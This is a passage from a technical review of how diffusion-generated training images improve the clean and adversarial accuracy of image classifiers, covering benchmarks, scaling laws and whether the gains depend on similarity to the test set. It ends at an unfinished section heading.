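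Avoiding the late decline explains only part of the benefit. At the last epoch of the 400-epoch runs, the network trained with generated images led by 9.3 points in clean accuracy and 19.0 in robust accuracy. If each network stops at its best epoch, the lead is still 6.9 and 9.1 points. Avoiding the decline therefore accounts for about a quarter of the clean lead and half of the robust one. Researchers usually stop early anyway, so the decline explains little of the gain over their normal results.

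Overfitting may still hurt accuracy indirectly, because a network whose training has to stop at epoch 86 cannot benefit from further training. With generated images, extending training from 400 to 2,400 epochs added 1.3 points of clean accuracy and 3.6 points of robust accuracy. Without them, doubling the length of training made even the best epoch slightly worse.

A large number of images is not enough if they are too similar. When Gowal and colleagues trained a network on BigGAN images alone, it had about 95% robust accuracy on new BigGAN images but only 43% on real ones. When they used DDPM images instead, it had about 64% on new DDPM images and 58% on real ones. The BigGAN images were apparently so uniform that the network could become robust on them without learning much about photographs.

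### How close the generated images must be

Sehwag, Mahloujifar and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Learning Meets Generative Models*, proved a limit on how much robustness can be lost between generated and real images. They define the average robustness of a classifier h, written Rob(h), as the average distance from an image to the nearest picture that h misclassifies. For real images D and generated images D̃ with the same class frequencies,

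$$|\mathrm{Rob}(h,\tilde D)-\mathrm{Rob}(h,D)| \;\le\; W(D,\tilde D)$$

The distance W is the smallest average change needed to turn the real images of each class into the generated ones. The proof pairs each real image with a generated one. If the two are a distance t apart, any misclassified image near one is at most t farther from the other, so average robustness on the real and generated images differs by at most the average t.

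The theorem supports the use of realistic generators, but it is about average distances, not accuracy at a fixed budget. It is also hard to apply because W is very difficult to estimate from samples of photographs. Sehwag and colleagues therefore trained networks to tell real images from generated ones while an attacker altered both. Their measure, ARC, adds up how far the networks' accuracy stays above chance as the attacker's budget grows. A low ARC means small changes are enough to make real and generated images indistinguishable.

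They prove that W is at least four times ARC. This means that a high ARC rules out a small distance, but a low ARC does not guarantee one. In their experiments, however, ARC worked better than the theorem requires. They trained ResNet-18 networks on one million images from each of seven generators and tested them on real CIFAR-10 images. Four of the generators are shown here:

| Generator | FID | ARC | Standard training: clean accuracy | Adversarial training: robust accuracy |
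|---|---|---|---|---|
| DDPM | 3.2 | 0.06 | 94.8% | 53.1% |
| StyleGAN | 2.9 | 0.32 | 91.2% | 45.0% |
| E2GAN | 11.3 | 1.19 | 92.7% | 39.6% |
| DiffBigGAN | 4.6 | 1.55 | 86.7% | 32.4% |

ARC ranked all seven correctly by robust accuracy, and FID did not. The comparison is not perfectly controlled, because a very accurate classifier labeled the DDPM and E2GAN images, while StyleGAN and DiffBigGAN generated images for a given class. Still, robust accuracy differed by 13.5 points between the DDPM and E2GAN images, which had the same labeler, so labels cannot explain all the differences.

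### Why standard training gains less

The same DDPM images are much less useful for standard training. Adversarial training reached 53.1% robust accuracy with them, compared with 48.7% with the real training set. Standard training reached 94.8% clean accuracy with them, while the larger standard networks in the earlier comparisons reached 95.2% to 96.0% with real images.

Pseudo-labels are one reason. Xing and colleagues show that in their linear models, standard training on unlimited pseudo-labeled data reproduces the model that assigned the labels. Adversarial training aims at a different model, which also depends on how the inputs vary, and label errors matter less as the attack gets stronger. In real networks, though, the pseudo-labeled internet images improved standard training a little.

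Small flaws in the generated images may be another reason. Without an attacker, a ResNet-18 could tell DDPM images from real ones 98.3% of the time, but this became almost impossible with even very small adversarial perturbations. The differences must lie in faint patterns that an attacker can erase. Adversarial training trains a network not to rely on such patterns, whereas a standard network may rely on them and learn wrong ones from generated images. This would explain why E2GAN images were better than StyleGAN images for standard training but worse for adversarial training. Standard training also has less to gain, since it needs fewer examples and is not prone to robust overfitting.

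More recent evidence is mixed. *Stylized Synthetic Augmentation further improves Corruption Robustness* (2025) notes that all the leading models on RobustBench for adversarial attacks use generated data, while those for ordinary image corruptions, such as noise and blur, use only rule-based alterations of real images. It also cites work in which generated images improved standard classification, so their benefit is not limited to adversarial training.

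If generated images barely improve a standard network on CIFAR-10, the clean-accuracy gap between the robust and standard networks is about the same whether the standard network was trained on the original images or on the enlarged set. This makes it easier to judge whether the gap has closed.

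## How much clean accuracy generated images add

In 2021, generated images nearly matched extra real images in robust accuracy but not in clean accuracy. The best WRN-70-16 trained with 500,000 extra real images from Tiny Images had 92.2% clean and 66.6% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. Gowal and colleagues trained the same architecture with 100 million images from the diffusion model DDPM and reached 88.7% and 66.1%. Two years later, Wang and colleagues used 50 million images from EDM, a better diffusion model, and reached 93.3% and 70.7%, both higher than the model trained with extra real images.

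Wang and colleagues changed both the diffusion model and the way they labeled the generated images. Their experiments on the smaller WRN-28-10 vary one factor at a time, which helps identify where the extra clean accuracy came from.

### The number of images

The first experiment varied only the number of generated images. All networks trained for 400 epochs, and AutoAttack measured their robust accuracy at the usual budget of 8/255.

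| Generated images | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84.6% | 54.4% |
| 50,000 | 86.2% | 55.7% |
| 100,000 | 88.2% | 58.9% |
| 200,000 | 89.7% | 59.9% |
| 500,000 | 90.8% | 62.8% |
| 1 million | 91.1% | 63.4% |
| 5 million | 91.2% | 64.1% |
| 50 million | 91.2% | 64.5% |

(The clean figure is the highest in each run. The robust figure comes from the epoch that did best on held-out images, so the two may belong to slightly different stages of training.)

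The first 100,000 images added 3.7 points of clean accuracy, more than half of the total gain. Going from 1 million to 50 million images added only 0.1 points, less than the standard deviation of 0.15 that Wang and colleagues found between five runs. Robust accuracy rose by 1.2 points over the same range, far more than chance would explain.

The short training time accounts for part of this plateau. Each epoch contained 35,000 generated images, so a network processed about 14 million, counting repeats, in 400 epochs. It trained on each image in the set of 1 million about 14 times, but never trained on most of the images in the set of 50 million.

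### Training length and network size

Longer training makes better use of a large set, but the benefit for clean accuracy runs out first. With 20 million generated images, a run of 1,200 epochs gave 92.4% clean and 66.3% robust accuracy. Doubling its length raised clean accuracy only to 92.6%, but robust accuracy by another point. (For what appears to be the same 2,400-epoch network, the paper's main comparison gives a clean accuracy of 92.4%. The difference is about as large as the variation between runs.)

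A larger network also helps robust accuracy more than clean accuracy. With 1 million generated images and 400 epochs, WRN-70-16 had 0.9 points more clean accuracy and 2.2 points more robust accuracy than WRN-28-10, which has about one-seventh as many parameters. At the speed Wang and colleagues report, training their best WRN-70-16 took nearly two weeks on eight A100 graphics processors.

Ordinary data augmentation added almost nothing to clean accuracy when the training data already included generated images. Wang and colleagues tried five methods, including CutMix, and clean accuracy stayed between 91.1% and 91.3%. Rebuffi and colleagues had found that CutMix raised the same architecture's clean accuracy by 1.8 points without generated images.

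### Image quality, labels and β

A diffusion model produces poor images if it takes too few denoising steps, so Wang and colleagues changed the number of steps to vary FID while keeping the number of images at 1 million. They also compared class-conditional and unconditional generators. A class-conditional generator produces an image of a requested class, so the label is known in advance. An unconditional generator isn't given a class, so a standard classifier assigns each image a pseudo-label afterward.

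| Generator | FID | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class-conditional, 5 steps | 35.5 | 88.9% | 57.8% |
| Class-conditional, 10 steps | 2.5 | 91.0% | 62.8% |
| Class-conditional, 20 steps | 1.8 | 91.1% | 63.4% |
| Unconditional, 20 steps | 2.0 | 89.8% | 62.5% |

Even the worst generated images raised clean accuracy by more than 4 points over training without generated images. Lowering FID from 35.5 to 2.5 added 2.0 points of clean accuracy and 5.0 points of robust accuracy, but the last improvement in FID added little to either.

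Class conditioning added 1.4 points of clean accuracy and 0.9 points of robust accuracy. The labels are a more likely cause than better FID, which cannot be the main reason because the class-conditional images with an FID of 2.5 gave higher clean accuracy than the unconditional ones with an FID of 2.0. The classifier that pseudo-labeled the unconditional images had 96.2% test accuracy, so some of its labels were probably wrong, and clean accuracy seems to depend on correct labels more than robust accuracy does.

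In 2021, Gowal and colleagues used an unconditional DDPM, and their WRN-28-10 with 100 million generated images had 87.5% clean and 63.4% robust accuracy. Wang and colleagues matched that robust accuracy with only 1 million EDM images, and their clean accuracy was 3.6 points higher. More than a point of that difference may come from the labels, so it shouldn't all be credited to more realistic images.

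The choice of β, the weight on the TRADES penalty for changed predictions, also affects every clean figure in this section. With 1 million generated images, Wang and colleagues got the following results:

| β | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 92.5% | 62.3% |
| 3 | 91.8% | 63.0% |
| 5 | 91.1% | 63.4% |
| 8 | 90.3% | 63.2% |

They chose β = 5 because it gave the best robust accuracy. Lowering it to 2 would have raised clean accuracy by 1.3 points and reduced robust accuracy by 1.0 point. Zhang and colleagues had found a much worse tradeoff without extra data, where lowering β from 6 to 1 lost about two points of robust accuracy for every point of clean accuracy gained. Generated images thus improve both accuracies at a fixed β and reduce how much of one is lost to raise the other.

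### A scaling law for adversarial training

A scaling law is a formula, fitted to many training runs, that predicts a network's loss from its size and the amount of training data. Bartoldson and colleagues developed the first such laws for adversarial training that also account for the quality of generated images. They trained eight wide residual networks, with 6 million to 316 million parameters, on up to 100 million images from seven generator settings. The networks saw almost every image only once.

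For a network with N parameters and D training images with an FID of F, their main formula is, with the fitted values filled in,

$$L = \frac{6.69}{N^{0.24}} + \frac{9.89\,(1+F)^{-0.28}}{D^{0.23}} + 0.48\,(1+F)^{0.16}$$

The first term is the loss due to the network's limited size. It shrinks slowly toward zero as the network grows. Doubling the number of parameters removes about 15% of it.

The second term is the loss due to the limited number of images, and doubling that number also removes about 15% of this loss. The factor (1 + F)^(−0.28) makes the term smaller for poor images, so there is less to gain from adding more of them.

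The third term contains neither N nor D, so it sets a floor on the loss that only better images can lower, not more data or computing power. A generator with a nonzero FID produces a mix of images that differs somewhat from the real one, and a network trained on unlimited samples learns that mix, including its flaws. Bartoldson and colleagues also fitted a line that converts loss into accuracy under a PGD attack. By this conversion, the floor corresponds to a robust accuracy of about 76% at an FID of 6.8, 84% at 1.65 (their best generator) and 90% at zero.

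Their largest network has 366 million parameters and trained on 500 million samples. At an FID of 1.65, the formula's three terms for this network are about 0.06, 0.08 and 0.56, so the floor is four-fifths of the predicted loss. Doubling the number of images would raise robust accuracy by about 0.8 points, and doubling the network's size by about 0.7. Perfect images would raise it by about 4 points with the same network and the same number of samples.

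The formula fitted badly when Bartoldson and colleagues included their worst images, with an FID of 35.5. A second version replaces the middle term with one in which poor quality limits the benefit of quantity:

$$\left(\frac{7000}{D} + (0.007\,F)^{2.7}\right)^{0.22}$$

Once the second term in the brackets outweighs the first, adding more images hardly helps. With the rounded values, this happens at a few hundred thousand images for an FID of 35.5, tens of millions for 6.8, and around a billion for 1.65. These are only orders of magnitude, because small changes in the exponent shift them a lot. Both versions lead to similar conclusions about the floor.

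Neither version predicts clean accuracy. The loss L is the TRADES loss with β = 5, which mixes clean and attacked performance, so two networks with the same L could differ in clean accuracy. The predicted limit of 90% applies only to robust accuracy and does not indicate whether the clean-accuracy gap can close.

The individual networks are more informative on this point:

| Network | Parameters | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
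|---|---|---|---|
| WRN-70-16, the earlier record by Wang and colleagues | 267 million | 93.3% | 70.7% |
| WRN-82-8, with the same computing budget | 79 million | 93.1% | 71.6% |
| WRN-94-16, the best network of Bartoldson and colleagues | 366 million | 93.7% | 73.7% |

WRN-94-16 used about seven times as much computation as the earlier record model and gained 3.0 points of robust accuracy but only 0.4 points of clean accuracy. For wide residual networks trained this way, clean accuracy seems to level off around 94%.

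The paper gives two correct figures for this network's training data, 500 million samples and 300 million unique images. Three generators supplied 100 million images each. Training went through two of these sets about one and a half times and the third about twice, which makes 500 million samples. The number of generated samples is slightly lower because one in eight training images came from CIFAR-10. Those original images were not essential, since another network trained only on 300 million generated images reached 93.3% clean and 71.7% robust accuracy.

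### Vision transformers

Vision transformers raised clean accuracy further. They usually need more data than convolutional networks such as WRN, and earlier attempts to make them robust on CIFAR-10 had fallen short. In 2025, Wu, Song and colleagues trained them on the 50 million EDM images that Wang and colleagues had published (*Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*).

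| Network | Epochs | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| WRN-70-16, from the earlier work | 2,000 | 93.3% | 70.7% |
| ViT-B/2, 85 million parameters | 2,000 | 94.4% | 71.3% |
| ViT-B/2 | 6,000 | 94.9% | 72.5% |
| ViT-L/2, 302 million parameters | 2,000 | 94.8% | 72.2% |
| ViT-L/2 | 10,000 | 95.8% | 75.0% |

Part of the improvement in the second row comes from β, which Wu and colleagues set to 3. With the usual β = 5, ViT-B/2 had 93.4% clean accuracy, practically the same as WRN-70-16. Lowering β did not make the transformer less robust. At β = 2, it reached 95.2% clean and 71.2% robust accuracy, both higher than at β = 5. Wu and colleagues did not report results below 2, so it is unclear whether lowering β further would help.

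The change of optimizer, the procedure that updates the weights, does not explain the advantage. Wu and colleagues switched to Lion because the usual optimizer worked badly for transformers. Training a WRN-28-10 with Lion raised its clean accuracy only from 92.4% to 92.5%.

Generated images help transformers far more than convolutional networks. In a shorter experiment, a ViT-B/2 trained on the original CIFAR-10 images alone had 77.2% clean accuracy and 56.9% robust accuracy under a PGD attack. Replacing a tenth of each batch with generated images raised these to 88.9% and 62.6%, and replacing nine-tenths raised them to 94.4% and 73.8%. Clean accuracy therefore rose by 17 points, compared with fewer than 7 for WRN-28-10. However, Wu and colleagues always tested the network from the end of training, so the ViT's low accuracy without generated images may partly reflect robust overfitting that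 early stopping would have reduced.

The best network of Bartoldson and colleagues took first place on RobustBench in July 2024. In Bunzel's 2026 comparison, the most robust model on the leaderboard had 93.6% clean accuracy and 75.3% robust accuracy. The top robust accuracy had risen by 1.6 points since 2024, but clean accuracy had not improved. ViT-L/2 is 0.3 points less robust than the 2026 leader but 2.2 points more accurate on clean images, so ranking networks by robust accuracy does not identify the one with the smallest clean-accuracy gap.

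### Learning from the generator's features

Huang and colleagues also raise clean accuracy by adding a training term that compares the classifier's features for an attacked image with a diffusion model's features for the original. A small network maps between the two sets of features during training, and neither it nor the diffusion model is needed afterward.

| Network and generated images | Without the extra term: clean / robust | With the extra term: clean / robust |
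|---|---|---|
| WRN-34-10, none | 84.6% / 55.3% | 89.2% / 57.7% |
| WRN-28-10, 1 million | 91.1% / 63.4% | 92.3% / 64.1% |
| WRN-28-10, 20 million | 92.4% / 67.3% | 93.2% / 67.9% |
| ViT-B/2, 50 million | 94.4% / 71.3% | 95.1% / 72.0% |

Without generated images, the features raised clean accuracy by 4.6 points. The gain fell to 1.2 points with 1 million images and to 0.7 or 0.8 points with 20 million or more. The features and the images therefore seem to supply much of the same information.

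Huang and colleagues tested whether features from any network trained on noisy images would help as much. They trained the same kind of encoder to classify noisy images and used its features in place of the diffusion model's. With 1 million generated images, robust accuracy fell to 62.6%, below the 63.4% reached without the extra term. So the benefit depends on the diffusion model having learned to reconstruct images.

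### CIFAR-100, SVHN and TinyImageNet

The gains in clean accuracy vary widely between datasets. TinyImageNet, the hardest of the three in the next table, has 200 classes and 100,000 training photographs of 64 × 64 pixels. The table gives clean accuracy, and robust accuracy at 8/255, for WRN-70-16 on CIFAR-100 and WRN-28-10 on the other two.

| Dataset | No generated images | DDPM images (2021) | EDM images (2023) |
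|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 60.9% / 30.0% | 60.5% / 33.5% | 75.2% / 42.7% |
| SVHN | 92.9% / 56.8% | 94.2% / 60.9% | 95.6% / 64.0% |
| TinyImageNet, generator trained on TinyImageNet | 51.6% / 21.6% | – | 53.6% / 23.4% |
| TinyImageNet, generator trained on ImageNet | 51.6% / 21.6% | 61.0% / 26.7% | 65.2% / 31.3% |

On CIFAR-100, the 1 million DDPM images of Gowal and colleagues improved robust accuracy but not clean accuracy. This may be because the classifier that labeled the images had only 80.0% test accuracy, so up to a fifth of the labels could have been wrong. Wang and colleagues avoided this problem with a class-conditional generator, which also had a much lower FID (2.1 instead of 5.6), and used up to 50 million images. With these images, clean accuracy rose by 14 points, to 6 points above the best earlier result with extra real images (69.2% clean and 36.9% robust accuracy).

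On TinyImageNet, the gain depended heavily on the generator's training data. A generator trained on TinyImageNet alone added 2.1 points of clean accuracy, while one trained on ImageNet added 13.6 points with the same number of generated images. TinyImageNet is a subset of ImageNet, so the second generator had learned from more than a million photographs that the classifier's own training set lacks. Its result belongs with the experiments on additional real data. The 2.1-point gain is a fairer measure of what the original 100,000 images can provide, and it is small even though the generator was modern. Having only 500 photographs per class may have limited the generator, but this cannot be the whole explanation, because CIFAR-100 has the same number per class. Wang and colleagues also trained the TinyImageNet network for a shorter time and on fewer images than their best CIFAR-100 network.

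### ImageNet and certified training

ImageNet has about 1.3 million training photographs, so a shortage of data should matter less. Gowal and colleagues added 5 million DDPM-generated images and trained a ResNet-152 at a budget of 4/255. After 100 epochs, clean accuracy was 66.1% with the generated images and 64.8% without them, and robust accuracy was 42.3% with them and 40.0% without. After 200 epochs, clean accuracy was 68.8% with them and 68.7% without, and robust accuracy was 45.3% with them and 44.4% without. Training longer on the real photographs could therefore provide most of the early benefit.

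Huang and colleagues got larger gains in 2026 with 4 million images from a newer generator:

| ImageNet, 4/255 | Adversarial training: clean / robust | With generated images | With generated images and diffusion features |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-B | 71.9% / 49.4% | 74.4% / 54.3% | 76.3% / 56.4% |
| ViT-B/16 | 73.8% / 51.6% | 74.7% / 54.9% | 76.9% / 55.5% |

For ViT-B/16, the diffusion features added more clean accuracy than the generated images did. Both networks started from DINOv3, which had already been trained on a large collection of other photographs, so these results do not show what training on ImageNet alone can achieve.

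Generated images also help certified training, which produces networks whose robustness can be proved for individual images. Altstidl, Dobre and colleagues (2023), in *Raising the Bar for Certified Adversarial Robustness with Diffusion Models*, tested four methods that limit how quickly a network's output can change with its input. If the top class leads the runner-up by a wide enough margin, no attack within the budget can change the predicted class. The budget lets the attacker change each pixel value by up to 8/255 for two of the methods, and limits the total length of the change to 36/255 for the other two.

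| Method on CIFAR-10 | No generated images: clean / certified | Best result with generated images: clean / certified |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞-dist Net (8/255 per value) | 57.2% / 34.0% | 62.0% / 37.5% |
| SortNet (8/255 per value) | 54.8% / 36.5% | 54.8% / 41.8% |
| LOT (36/255 in total) | 76.6% / 64.4% | 81.4% / 69.1% |
| GloroNet (36/255 in total) | 79.3% / 65.2% | 80.3% / 68.1% |

Adding generated images raised clean accuracy by nearly 5 points for two methods and by 1 point for GloroNet, but not at all for SortNet, although SortNet gained 2.7 points on CIFAR-100. Using 10 million images instead of 5 million made little difference for any method. Even with a very small attack budget, the best of these networks remained about 15 points below a standard WRN-28-10 in clean accuracy on CIFAR-10. Limiting how quickly a network's output can change restricts which functions it can represent, and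 more images do not remove that restriction.

### The gap that remains

The first yardstick is a standard network trained on the original images. For WRN-28-10, Wang and colleagues report standard accuracies of 96.2% on CIFAR-10 and 80.5% on CIFAR-100, and Gowal and colleagues report 96.5% on SVHN. The best robust WRN-28-10 networks trained with EDM images then leave the following gaps:

| Dataset | Gap without generated images | Gap with generated images | Share closed |
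|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 11.7 points | 3.7 points | 68% |
| CIFAR-100 | about 20 points | 7.9 points | about 60% |
| SVHN | 3.7 points | 1.0 point | 73% |

The CIFAR-100 starting point comes from a slightly different network, WRN-34-10. Robust accuracy rose by 7 to 13 points in all three cases, so the smaller gap did not come from a loss of robustness.

Under a weaker attack on CIFAR-10, which limits the total length of the change to 128/255, a WRN-28-10 trained with 50 million generated images reached 95.2% clean and 83.6% robust accuracy. Its clean accuracy was 1.0 point below the standard network's. ViT-L/2 reached 97.0% clean accuracy, higher than the standard WRN-28-10, and 86.1% robust accuracy.

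At the full budget of 8/255, ViT-L/2 misclassifies 424 clean test images, close to the same standard network's 385. On CIFAR-100, it has 44.1% robust accuracy and 82.5% clean accuracy, 2.0 points more than the standard WRN-28-10. Replacing a standard WRN-28-10 with a robust model could therefore mean little or no loss of clean accuracy. But the transformer has eight times as many parameters and trained on 50 million additional images. It is still 3.7 points behind the best standard model on record for CIFAR-10, which has 99.5% clean accuracy.

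The stricter yardstick requires a standard network trained on the same generated images, and none of these papers reports one. Earlier experiments allow a rough estimate for WRN-28-10 on CIFAR-10, where half a million extra real images raised standard accuracy by 0.4 to 1.2 points. If generated images did the same, the remaining gap would be about 4 to 5 points, and they would have closed around 60% of the original gap. If they did not help the standard network, the gap would stay at 3.7 points.

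No such estimate exists for ViT-L/2, whose standard accuracy on these images could be well above 96%. Producing one would take much less computation than the experiment Wu and colleagues ran, since Bartoldson and colleagues calculate that a step of adversarial training takes about nine times as much computation as a step of standard training.

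## Whether the gains from generated images depend on the test set

Most of the gains from generated images were measured on the same 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images. Pan, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking RobustBench*, argue that these tests may overstate how robust the networks are on new images. They compared images by the features a neural network computes from them, so two images can count as similar even when their pixels differ a lot. By this measure, generated sets were much closer to the test set than the original training images were. The test images that benefited most from the generated data also had the closest matches in it. Training on a small share of the generated images, such as the 1% most similar to the test set, gave robustness comparable to training on all of them.

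Pan and colleagues call this an "implicit information advantage", in which a network in effect trains on near-duplicates of the test images. They don't allege cheating, because they think random sampling on such a large scale naturally produces close matches. All three findings concern robustness, so other evidence is needed to tell whether the same applies to clean accuracy. The question also affects current work, because Huang and colleagues were still training in 2026 on the sets of 1 to 50 million images that Wang and colleagues had published.

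### Why close matches are to be expected

The generators behind the CIFAR-10 results learned only from the 50,000 training images. (The TinyImageNet generator trained on ImageNet is an exception.) If the training and test images are independent draws from the same source, the generated images carry no information about which pictures ended up in the test set T. For any classifier h trained without T,

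$$\mathbb{E}_T\big[\text{accuracy of } h \text{ on } T\big] = \text{accuracy of } h \text{ on new images from the same source}$$

This holds no matter how closely some generated images resemble the test images. *New Paradigm of Adversarial Training* (2024), which proposes a competing method, also accepts that generated-data methods seem to make fair use of the same training set. Its main objection is to the amount of computation they need.

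A larger set is also more likely to contain the closest match to a test image. Suppose a generator's images were as good as new photographs. If we pooled 1 million of them with the 50,000 originals, every image would be equally likely to be the closest match to a given test image. The closest match would then be a generated image 95% of the time, or 99.9% of the time with 50 million. A million new photographs would give the same result as a million generated images, so the first finding is unusual only if the two sets are the same size.

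Gowal and colleagues used equal numbers of training, test and generated images in their nearest-neighbor comparison. About 30% of the DDPM images had a test image as their nearest neighbor, and 29% had a training image. The DDPM images were therefore about as close to the test images as to the images the DDPM was trained on.

The second finding also has an ordinary explanation. Test images of common scenes have more generated images near them than unusual test images do. A network that improves most where it has the most examples is generalizing normally, and it would improve just as much on new pictures of common scenes.

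### What selecting by similarity can establish

The third finding is different because choosing images by their similarity to the test set uses the test set, so the formula above no longer applies to a network trained on them. Each chosen image has a label and closely resembles a test image, so the network may do better on these 10,000 test images than on new ones. The experiment shows that a small set can be enough for this particular test, but not that the same images account for the benefit of the full set, which was not selected this way.

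How surprising the result is also depends on what an unselected 1% would achieve. In the 400-epoch runs of Wang and colleagues, 500,000 generated images, 1% of 50 million, gave 94% of the gain in clean accuracy and 83% of the gain in robust accuracy. A result like that can be explained without close matches. If the full set has 1 million images, 1% is only 10,000, and matching the full set with so few would be much more surprising, because 50,000 unselected images in the same runs added only 1.6 points of clean accuracy and 1.3 points of robust accuracy.

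The benefit of a small unselected set varies between studies, however. Ouyang, Xie and Cheng (2022), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness Through the Contrastive-Guided Diffusion Process*, trained the same architecture, WRN-28-10, on images from DDIM, a faster variant of DDPM:

| Unselected DDIM images | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 82.0% | 50.4% |
| 50,000 | 84.1% | 56.3% |
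| 200,000 | 84.9% | 57.8% |
| 1 million | 85.7% | 59.9% |

Here the first 50,000 images gave more than half of the total gain in both accuracies. The starting network was 4 points less robust than Wang and colleagues' network, which may be why the first images helped more. A network trained on a selected 1% of images should therefore be compared with one trained on a random 1% from the same generator, using the same training settings.

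### Duplicates and copied training images

The reply that the generator never saw the test set depends on the training and test images being independent, which is not quite true of CIFAR-10. Barz and Denzler (2019), in *Do We Train on Test Data?*, used a network's features to find the nearest training image for each test image. One of them then inspected the pairs in order of distance, because a fixed cutoff would have produced many false matches. They found 286 test images with a duplicate or near-duplicate in the training set and another 39 with one elsewhere in the test set.

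These duplicates make the test easier. A standard ResNet-110 misclassified none of the test images that have a duplicate in the training set, but 5.3% of the whole test set. When Barz and Denzler replaced the duplicates with new pictures, the error of a standard WRN-28-10 rose from 3.9% to 4.3%. The 96% clean accuracy used to measure the gap is therefore slightly inflated. The accuracy of robust networks is probably inflated too, but nobody has measured by how much.

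The duplicates have too small an effect to explain the gains from generated images. In Wang and colleagues' runs, these images raised clean accuracy by 6.6 points, or 660 test images. Even if the duplicates had corrected 286 errors, they would account for less than half of that gain. Barz and Denzler mention another study's estimate that 8% of the images are duplicates, so this upper limit depends on how duplicates are defined. But the duplicates are in the original training set, so the networks without generated images also trained on them. A generator could add to their influence only by producing more variants of them.

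Diffusion models sometimes reproduce their training images. *PRIVET* (2025), which presents a method for detecting such copies, shows generated images that look nearly identical to a training image. This copying does not support the objection, because the copies add nothing new to the training set. They could bring the network closer to the test images only through the duplicates just described.

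The same example shows a weakness in measuring similarity by features. *PRIVET* compares images using DINOv2, a network trained on a large collection of photographs. By DINOv2's features, the copies were almost twice as far from the training image as that image's own duplicate was, so they did not look like copies. Loose criteria have the opposite problem and count too many images as near-duplicates. *Out-distribution aware Self-training in an Open World Setting* (2020) calculates that, under one earlier definition, Tiny Images contains nearly 14 million near-duplicates of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images. A stricter procedure, which also compared how similar the pictures look, removed only 24,000. High similarity between features is therefore weak evidence that a generated image is a near-duplicate in the usual sense.

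Experiments with real images suggest that the gains don't require near-duplicates of test images. Carmon and colleagues excluded pictures close to the test images from their 500,000 extra images, and clean accuracy still rose by about 5 points. In ordinary image classification, *Big Transfer (BiT)* (2019) found that removing near-duplicates from several test sets barely changed the results of networks trained on very large collections.

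### Results on other test sets

If the gains depended on close matches to the CIFAR-10 test images, they should shrink on pictures that nobody had used for testing before. One suitable set is CIFAR-10.1, which other researchers later collected from Tiny Images to check whether CIFAR-10 classifiers work on new pictures. Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *OODRobustBench*, tested robust networks on this set and many others. Among adversarially trained networks, accuracy on CIFAR-10 predicted accuracy on CIFAR-10.1 almost perfectly, with an R² of 0.97 for clean and 0.99 for robust accuracy. (An R² of 1 would mean that all networks lie exactly on a straight line.)

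A high R² does not rule out a small advantage. At 0.99, the typical distance from the line is a tenth of the spread between networks, so an inflation of about a point in some networks could go unnoticed. The individual results in the next table are more informative. The "shifted" figures give equal weight to four other image sets, including CIFAR-10.1, and to 15 kinds of corruption such as noise, blur and fog.

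| Network | Extra images | Clean: CIFAR-10 / shifted | Robust: CIFAR-10 / shifted |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRADES (2019) | None | 84.9% / 66.5% | 52.7% / 31.7% |
| WRN-70-16 (2020) | Real | 91.1% / 73.2% | 66.0% / 42.6% |
| WRN-70-16 (2021) | DDPM | 88.7% / 70.7% | 66.2% / 42.8% |
| WRN-70-16 with CutMix (2021) | Real | 92.2% / 74.9% | 66.8% / 42.6% |
| WRN-28-10 (2023) | EDM | 92.4% / 75.0% | 67.3% / 42.3% |
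| WRN-70-16 (2023) | EDM | 93.3% / 76.0% | 70.8% / 44.5% |

The WRN-28-10 trained with EDM images leads the TRADES network in clean accuracy by 7.5 points on CIFAR-10 and by 8.5 points on the shifted sets, so there is no sign that the lead depends on the original test images. The two networks also differ in other ways, so the lead is not due only to the generated images.

In robust accuracy, the same network's lead falls from 14.7 to 10.7 points. That might look like support for the objection, but robust accuracy shrinks in a similar way for networks trained with real images. Li and colleagues fitted lines to all their CIFAR-10 networks, and averaging the lines for new collections and for corruptions gives

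$$\text{shifted robust accuracy} \approx 0.72 \times \text{robust accuracy on CIFAR-10} - 5.2$$

in percentage points. All six networks lie within about a point of this line. The two trained with EDM images fall slightly below it, but so does the TRADES network, which had no extra images, while the one trained with DDPM images lies slightly above it. Any penalty specific to generated images must therefore be small compared with their total benefit.

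The corrupted images are altered versions of the CIFAR-10 test pictures, so only the four new collections contain pictures from outside that set. This makes the near-perfect correlation on CIFAR-10.1 better evidence than the averages in the table. Croce and colleagues had earlier found a similar relation on CIFAR-10.1 with far fewer networks.

### Choosing images without the test set

Other studies have tried to make generated images more useful without using the test images. Sehwag and colleagues used the kind of network behind their ARC measure to pick the generated images that were hardest to tell apart from real ones. At the usual kind of budget, this raised robust accuracy by only 0.5 points on average over a random choice, so greater realism in general helps a little. A much larger gain from similarity to the test images would suggest an advantage specific to that test set.

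Ouyang and colleagues instead made the generated classes easier to tell apart. In the two-Gaussian model, they replaced the class centers ±μ with ±cμ for the generated points. With c above 1, fewer points are enough than in the theorem of Carmon and colleagues, because the sufficient number shrinks in proportion to 1/c. In a simulation with 100 inputs, ten generated points with c = 1.5 gave 94.0% clean and 76.0% robust accuracy, while ten points from the real distribution gave 90.2% and 68.4%. The most useful training points were thus not the ones most like the test data. (The simulation used the true μ to place the generated classes, and a real generator would have to estimate it.)

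For photographs, a term added to the diffusion process pushed generated images apart in feature space. With 1 million DDIM images, clean accuracy rose from 85.7% to 86.3%, while robust accuracy stayed at about 60%.

The choice of images mattered much more for small sets. Ouyang and colleagues compared four selection rules, none of which uses the test images. With 50,000 images, clean accuracy ranged from 79.9% to 83.9% and robust accuracy from 49.5% to 55.2% under a slightly stronger test. With 1 million, the ranges narrowed to 1.5 and 1.1 points. The best rule for the small set picked images that would change an already trained network most during adversarial training. With 50,000 images chosen this way, clean and robust accuracy were both within 2 points of those reached with 1 million.

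### An experiment that could decide the matter

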